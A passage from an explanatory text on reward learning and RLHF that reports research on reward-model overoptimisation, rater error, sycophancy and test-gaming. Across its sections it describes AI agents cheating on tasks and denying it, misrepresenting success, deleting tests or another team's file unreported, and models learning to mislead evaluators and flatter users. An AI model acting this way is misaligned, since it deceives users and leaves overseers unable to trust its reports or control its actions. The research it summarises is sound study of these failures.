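To see how this works, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The predicted score grows very roughly in proportion to d, so suppose that it equals d:

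| Responses to choose from | d | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.40 |

The true score peaks at about 0.83, when there are around 43 responses to choose from. A developer who could see only the predicted score would have no reason to stop adding responses at that point.

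The curves describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small reward model of 12 million parameters choosing the answer:

| Responses to choose from | Chosen answer | Predicted score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
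| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer, but the gold model, which is only a substitute for people, scored the pothole slightly higher.

### Why the true score falls

Part of the gap between predicted and true scores comes from ordinary noise. Suppose each predicted score is the true score plus a random error, and that the true scores and errors vary equally. A response that seems 2 points better than average will then be only 1 point better on average, because responses with high predicted scores tend to have positive errors. This kind of noise makes the true score rise more slowly, but doesn't make it fall.

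Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even ones far too long to be useful. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their true scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between predicted and true scores was about the same. In the traffic simulations of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks found worse exploits. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they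 think more capable systems might one day manipulate a reward model deliberately, which could break these patterns.

### Fresh ratings

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much new judgments help. Suppose a developer splits the training into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score rises by

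β × d × ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds then helps by the same amount, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared responses that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most versions of the method improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

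Training each reward model on the judgments from all the rounds worked far better than the alternatives, including using only the latest judgments. Restarting each policy from the original model was safer than continuing from the previous policy, because policies that went wrong early often failed to recover. These policies had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to a modern chatbot.

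### Penalties and early stopping

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, but the penalty raised the predicted score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

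Early stopping is simple if the developer knows when to stop, but the predicted score doesn't show when output quality peaks, so someone has to judge new outputs during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to test the final system on fresh human judgments, however high its reward model score is.

Neither remedy improves the reward model. In the best-of-n example, no penalty or stopping rule could raise the true score above 0.83. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recommends both limiting how far the policy moves and changing the reward, because a limit doesn't fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward still fails under very aggressive optimisation.

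### Several reward models

A response that exploits one reward model may not fool another. Christiano and colleagues averaged three, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied the approach in language models. How well it works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for the variance of the average's error:

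variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

J is the number of reward models, σ² is the variance of each one's error, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If σ² is 1, the results are:

| Number of reward models | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Reward models that learn from similar data tend to share errors, and optimisation can find those errors. When errors are partly shared, even an ensemble of a hundred models can't reduce the variance below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab report that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation in earlier experiments, and that they helped more when the models already differed before learning from the comparisons.

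Afrin and Shihab also proved that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. Without further assumptions, finding such an error requires an outside measure of quality, such as new human judgments or an automatic check.

### How well do recent reward models resist?

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one with a deliberate flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. About two thirds of the pairs concerned law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add the flaw while keeping its length and structure. Guessing would pick the good answer half the time.

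The reward models picked the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs on average, but when the flaw in the other answer was a missing caveat, one model picked the good answer only 21 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A policy trained on such a reward model could learn to leave out caveats, even if the reward model did well on everything else. Larger models weren't reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters scored lower on average than one with 3 billion.

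Liu and colleagues also found a repair that takes little compute. The last layer of a reward model multiplies numbers that represent the answer by a set of weights. Using examples that the reward model had scored wrongly, they identified which patterns in these numbers were associated with the flaws, and changed the weights to reduce the patterns' influence. This raised the success rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the types of flaw they targeted. On the other types, it fell slightly in three of the eight models. The method can correct a flaw only if it has examples of it, but a policy in training may exploit flaws that nobody has listed.

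Other researchers automatically search for a reward model's failures and train the model on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports that this made a reward model more robust, and that policies trained with it still wrote readable and varied text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with hardened reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model, and an AI judge preferred their answers, though the judge may share some of the reward model's errors.

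### What continued rating costs

Continued rating is the best-supported way to catch exploits that raters can see, but longer training requires more comparisons. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, their 6,800 comparisons per game would take about nine hours. The rate of comparisons fell during training to about a tenth of its initial level, but it never reached zero. Training for another 50 million steps on the same schedule would take about 1,700 more comparisons.

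Collecting more judgments of the same behaviour is a poor substitute for collecting judgments of new behaviour. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all between responses from the starting model. The best true score that a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence that a policy can safely use grows with ln M. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a million to double that divergence, and the true score would rise by only about 41 percent.

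Fresh ratings avoid some of this waste because they concern what the policy does now. However, raters can correct an exploit only if it appears in the samples they see. Training usually makes an exploit more common if it raises the reward, which is why raters of Atari clips soon come across it. But a chatbot might use an exploit only for a rare kind of request. If it appeared in one response in 100,000, then 6,800 comparisons of two randomly chosen responses would have about a 13 percent chance of including it.

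## What happens when the raters are wrong, rushed or flattered?

In the 2017 work on learning from preferences, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its hand between the camera and an object, which looked like a grasp to raters. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

New ratings stopped the endless rallies in Pong because the raters could see the problem. With the robot hand, the raters were mistaken, so a reward model could have predicted all their choices correctly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour, and more comparisons from the same camera would not have helped.

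Other faults in ratings do less harm. Suppose clip A is better than clip B by 1 point of reward, so that careful raters choose it 73 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, different faults have these effects:

| Raters | Share choosing A | Reward gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 73% | 1.00 |
| One in five answers at random | 68% | 0.78 |
| One in five deliberately reverses their choice | 64% | 0.57 |
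| All see a false cue worth 2 points to B | 27% | −1.00 |

Carelessness, and even sabotage by a minority of raters, weakens the signal but still leaves the better output ahead, and collecting more comparisons can make up for the loss. If all the raters share a mistake that leads them to prefer the worse output, more comparisons only reinforce the error in the reward model.

### A liking for agreement

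Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's workers had made between helpful responses. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although the workers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature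 changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Training can magnify a small preference like this. Suppose two responses are equally good, but agreeing with the user raises the chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. The reward gap is then

ln (0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

If the starting model agrees half the time and the KL penalty has a strength β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11, so it agrees 92 percent of the time.

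Real training had more mixed results. Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made some forms less common. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the raters can't be the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote persuasive responses that agreed with 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored these higher than a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and they probably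 didn't know the answer.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm their actions or didn't. Those who used the affirming chatbot rated its responses about 9 percent higher in quality, but they also came away 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. People who rate advice right after reading it don't yet know what will happen if they follow it.

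Many measurements of sycophancy ignore the fact that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined Anthropic's data, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from five countries that aims to capture differing values.

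| Data | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters don't all reward flattery, and the result depends on who they are and what the developer asks them. Even justified agreement carries some risk, because a model trained on comparisons where agreement often wins may learn to agree in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training models on these comparisons.

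### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

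Suppose a reward combines a primary signal with a weighted score from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the users' ratings have more than about 57 percent of the primary signal's weight.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as the wrong call. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to justify its release, so a fault that users liked could get through both steps.

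The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note about the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and block a release over testers' doubts even if users like the model.

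OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change may have contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT team before leaving OpenAI, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. In comments quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

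### Convincing and wrong

A well-argued wrong answer is harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes such answers more common. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. These judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

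| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, people's judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, people's approval rate for the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the worst case, people judged the outputs less accurately than chance. Evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong outputs, by about 24 points for questions and 18 for programs. Broadly, the models had learned to make wrong answers look well supported and to write faulty programs that passed the checks people usually made.

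The programming result is less direct evidence about ratings because there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how their evaluators worked. Both models also had only 7 billion parameters. More time might have helped the evaluators, but time alone doesn't fix the problem in training. The reward in the table's second row was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and it led to the largest increase in errors.

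### Fifteen minutes for 500 words

Paid raters can face similar time limits. For *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, a *Guardian* investigation, Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products. One had to finish each task within ten minutes. Another's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. A third, who was not an expert, was entering details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

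When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on an answer. One worker said in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. High agreement between raters can therefore be misleading if it is measured after such meetings.

Google told the *Guardian* that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings would mainly distort what Google knows about its products. But they might still affect the models indirectly. WIRED reported, in an article excerpted on Slashdot, that GlobalLogic seemed to be using its raters to train an AI system that could take over the rating. That system could learn the raters' mistakes.

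Some raters get AI to do the work for them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the news site 404 Media, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said people used AI "all the time". Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words and very quick completion. Their instructions forbid AI detection software because it is unreliable.

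Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked for various AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. As the first table suggests, a few raters like this do limited damage. Raters who consult the same chatbot could do more damage because they would share its mistakes, and their agreement would look like a sign of good work. The developer would be getting AI feedback without having chosen the AI or its instructions. Neither investigation measured how many ratings were affected or how accurate they were.

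### When raters disagree

Raters can be careful and honest and still disagree. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Another group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. An agreement rate of 73 percent has at least two possible explanations:

- Everyone wants the same thing, but each rater picks the better answer only 84 percent of the time. Two raters then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73 percent of cases.
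- Nobody makes mistakes, but 84 percent of raters want one thing and 16 percent want the opposite. Two raters picked at random again agree in 73 percent of cases.

Averaging raters' judgments is sensible when they disagree because of mistakes, but it overrules the minority when they disagree because they want different things. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

Averaging can also produce a result that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the raters like brief answers best and half like detailed ones best, while both groups put medium answers second:

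| Comparison | Group that likes brief answers | Group that likes detailed answers | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief beats detailed | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| Medium beats brief | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium beats detailed | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Suppose one group of raters likes brief answers best, another likes long answers best, and both rank medium answers second. A reward model trained on everyone's choices gives medium answers the highest reward, so a policy trained on it gives everyone their second choice. If more than about three quarters of the raters preferred brief answers, brief answers would get the highest reward instead, and the other group would get the answers it liked least.

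Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose learning the main ways in which raters differ, even if nobody recorded who gave which answer. Their method works like this:

1. A neural network represents each trajectory as a list of numbers.
2. For each comparison, the system subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's.
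3. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the main directions in which these differences vary. In driving, one might run from slow to fast. The system keeps both ends, because people may want either.
4. A new user answers some comparisons, and the system weights the directions by how well they predict the answers.

The weight of each direction is proportional to

exp(average of ln p)

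where p is the probability that the direction gives to each of the user's answers. Suppose there are only two directions, "faster" and "slower", and "faster" gives each answer a probability of 80 percent. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves a net preference of 0.6 for speed. The system uses the weighted sum as that user's reward and trains a policy on it.

Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks with several competing objectives, such as driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. Their method predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier one that required each answer to be linked to its rater, and took much less compute to train. But it trains a separate policy for each user, which would take a lot of compute for a large chatbot.

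A more personalized system may also flatter more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 chatbots they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points.

A developer who trains one model for everyone has to decide whose judgments count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. More than 96 percent of the training data was in English. By the time OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and the company conceded that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

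### Telling raters what to value

Developers can write better instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training raters, or even rewording the question, can change their choices. OpenAI now uses instructions against sycophancy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and criticise several responses. Their guides ask for a style that is "appropriately warm", and internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Raters also have less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery, because they are reading someone else's conversation. Cox gives no figures on whether this has made ChatGPT less sycophantic.

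Raters' instructions also determine which aim comes first when aims conflict. InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. This may partly explain why InstructGPT followed harmful instructions so readily.

Raters cannot learn from instructions whether an unfamiliar claim is true. An AI assistant might help by checking facts or pointing out a suspicious step. Sharma and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both call for work on helping raters, but neither group tested such an assistant. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of a faulty program in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues'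 own experiment. A tool that catches planted mistakes may therefore miss those that arise in ordinary training.

### AI raters

Developers can also replace some of the raters with a language model, which chooses between responses using principles the developers have written. The reward model then learns from these choices as it would from a person's. For example, Claude 2's reward model learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. AI raters don't get tired or need a fixed time limit, but they can be biased too.

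A written request for truthful answers can make a reward model less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues added an exchange to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The responses the model selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected without the exchange, but it still fell far short of choosing a truthful response every time one was available.

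The wording of the principles can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and for their opposites. They then trained copies of a small model on an AI judge's scores. With instructions that favoured the values, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 37.9 percent with neutral instructions and 36.9 percent with the opposite ones. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

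These differences are small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. But the experiment shows how the goal is then specified by whoever writes the principles, who may be another AI model, rather than by the raters. The request to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, yet the model's instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who read that instruction could delete it, whereas a similar bias spread across thousands of human comparisons would be much harder to find.

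## When is a written reward still the better choice, and can the two be combined?

When a program marks an answer, flattery can't raise the score. For a mathematics problem with one correct answer, a few lines of code can extract the model's final answer and compare it with the correct one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the developer needs neither raters nor a reward model. Lambert writes that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, were the first models trained successfully with such verifiable rewards, and that the rest of the industry soon followed.

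During training, the model attempts each problem several times, the algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the same problems. Developers usually go through example answers once or twice, but they may go through problems with verifiable rewards hundreds or thousands of times. A model that attempted 1,000 problems 16 times each, and repeated this 500 times, would produce eight million answers. A person marking one answer a minute would need about 133,000 hours to mark them all, whereas a program marks each in a fraction of a second and applies the same standard to every answer.

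With this method, as with sparse rewards in general, a model that fails every attempt learns nothing. This may be why the method only became practical with the stronger models of about 2024 onwards. Developers still also train these models on human preferences, because a correct answer can be unpleasant to read.

### Scoring a coding task

Programs have no single correct text, so developers run them on tests instead. In an example from Lambert, the model has to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence starts with 0 and 1, and every later number is the sum of the previous two. The tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. Suppose the model makes four attempts:

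| Attempt | fib(0) | fib(1) | fib(10) | Reward if all tests must pass | Reward as share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the previous two numbers | 0 | 1 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the same but starts with 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 89 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Returns n unchanged | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Looks up the three expected answers in a list | 0 | 1 | 55 | 1 | 1 |

Many training algorithms compare each reward with the average for the same problem. If an attempt must pass every test to earn a reward, the average here is 0.5, and the first and last attempts both score above it and become more likely. Partial credit helps when no attempt passes every test, but here it gives a program that adds nothing a higher reward than one whose only error is a wrong starting value.

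The last attempt is a cheat that earns the same reward as the correct program. A hidden test, such as whether fib(7) is 13, would catch it. The tests also don't measure speed, so Lambert's sample solution earns the full reward even though it calls itself twice for every number above 1 and would need about 40 billion calls to compute fib(50).

### Passing the check without doing the task

Lambert writes that models trained on mathematics and code are robust to overoptimisation, which is why most developers add no learned reward. Recent tests of AI agents are less reassuring. An agent that can run commands, edit files and search the internet can also look for the answers or tamper with the check.

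Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that an agent passes by submitting a secret text. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 percent of the time. Some found published solutions online, and others read the secret from the test system's files. A developer who used this check as a reward would have rewarded cheating in more than a third of the successful runs. Explicit instructions not to cheat helped, and the strictest version cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but instructions made four models cheat more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on such tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

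Models differ enormously in how often they cheat on more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from the same test that appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

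| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than fooling a test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Deleting the file would still have earned the agent a reward based on free disk space.

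Cheating is less common in everyday use than in the worst of these results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that the tests were converted.

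An agent's instructions and its teammates' behavior also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

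All these studies tested finished models, so they can't show how much of the cheating came from training with verifiable rewards. But the best models' low cheating rates suggest that developers can reduce cheating substantially.

### Written criteria for answers that no program can mark

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, which a language model applies one by one. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get *nearly* verifiable rewards for tasks without a correct answer, and reports that they have improved models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. One of the examples concerns a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria, some marked as hard rules and others as principles. Suppose a developer uses four of them and gives each hard rule 5 points and each principle 2:

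| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names exactly five artefacts | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes each from a different culture and period | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains what is mysterious about each | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Is clear, accurate and well organised | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | 17 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 12/17 = 0.71 |

Developers usually have a language model write a separate rubric for every prompt, sometimes with an ideal answer as a guide. One set of instructions for writing science rubrics specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with negative points for common mistakes.

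A developer can read a rubric, see which criterion lowered an answer's score, and change it. But the model that applies the rubric still has to judge whether an explanation is mysterious enough, and it can make the same mistakes as other AI raters. An answer also gets no credit for qualities the rubric doesn't list. In the museum rubric, the main protection against invented artefacts is the word "accurately" in one of the lower-priority criteria.

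### Repairing a written reward

Many written rewards are mostly right. High average speed is a sensible aim for a highway, except that cars can achieve it by blocking the on-ramp, as in the simulation by Pan and colleagues. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn only a correction:

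repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. The correction g is a neural network whose output starts at zero. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

1. It trains a policy on the repaired reward.
2. It collects trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be mediocre. For the highway, the reference policy imitates a few examples of human driving.
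3. A rater compares trajectories from the two policies.
4. It fits g to all the comparisons so far.

The comparison with ordinary driving matters because it shows the rater a blocked ramp next to an open one. The loss for g has three terms:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] + λ₂ × average of g(W)²

where g(A) is the total correction over trajectory A.

- The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, which makes the repaired reward fit the rater's choices.
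- The λ₁ term covers pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. It penalises any correction to either trajectory.
- The λ₂ term covers pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. W is the trajectory that the rater preferred, and the term penalises any correction to it.

This leaves one cheap way to fix a wrong ranking, which is to lower the reward of the trajectory that the rater rejected. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to a drive with a blocked ramp and 8 to one with normal merging, and the rater prefers normal merging. With λ₂ at 1 and this single pair, the options are:

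| Correction | Blocked ramp | Normal merging | Predicted chance of preferring normal merging | λ₂ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 12% | 0 |
| Add 4 to normal merging | 10 | 12 | 88% | 16 |
| Take 4 from the blocked ramp | 6 | 8 | 88% | 0 |

Both corrections explain the rater's choice equally well. But the normal driving came from the mediocre reference policy, so raising its reward could teach the new policy to copy the reference policy's faults. When the researchers used only the preference loss, the repaired rewards did overvalue the reference policy's poor actions, and performance was lower and less stable.

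The design assumes that written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much. That was true of the CoastRunners boat and of most of the cases that Krakovna and colleagues collected. In case the assumption is wrong, PBRR reduces λ₁ and λ₂ from round to round, which gives the comparisons more influence.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the highway, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and a grid world where a program has to water tomatoes. After two rounds of corrections, it did substantially better than learning a reward from scratch on three of the four tasks, but only matched it on the highway. No other method tested finished ahead of PBRR on any task within the allowed number of comparisons. PBRR was also more stable on every task except insulin dosing, where training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

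The researchers simulated all the preference labels from the true reward, with some random error. Each comparison covered two whole trajectories, and an insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps. A real doctor would need a good summary to compare two of those, and might miss the fault that the correction should fix. The results are good evidence that a flawed reward is a useful starting point, but they don't show how much human time it would save.

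### Learning the weights

A designer may also know what should count in a reward but not how much. After watching practitioners tune Lunar Lander's eight weights by hand, Muslimani and colleagues had a computer choose them by maximising the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), the score for agreement with a person's comparisons. The original score counts pairs, so it changes in jumps, and training needs a measure that changes smoothly. Soft-TAC provides one:

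Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × (G(A) − G(B)))

loss = 1 − Soft-TAC

G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two trajectories under the reward. The label y is 1 if the rater preferred A and −1 if the rater preferred B. tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats judgments that strongly contradict the reward model. The table shows how hard one judgment pulls on the difference between the two returns, with α at 1:

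| Predicted lead of the clip that the rater rejected | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

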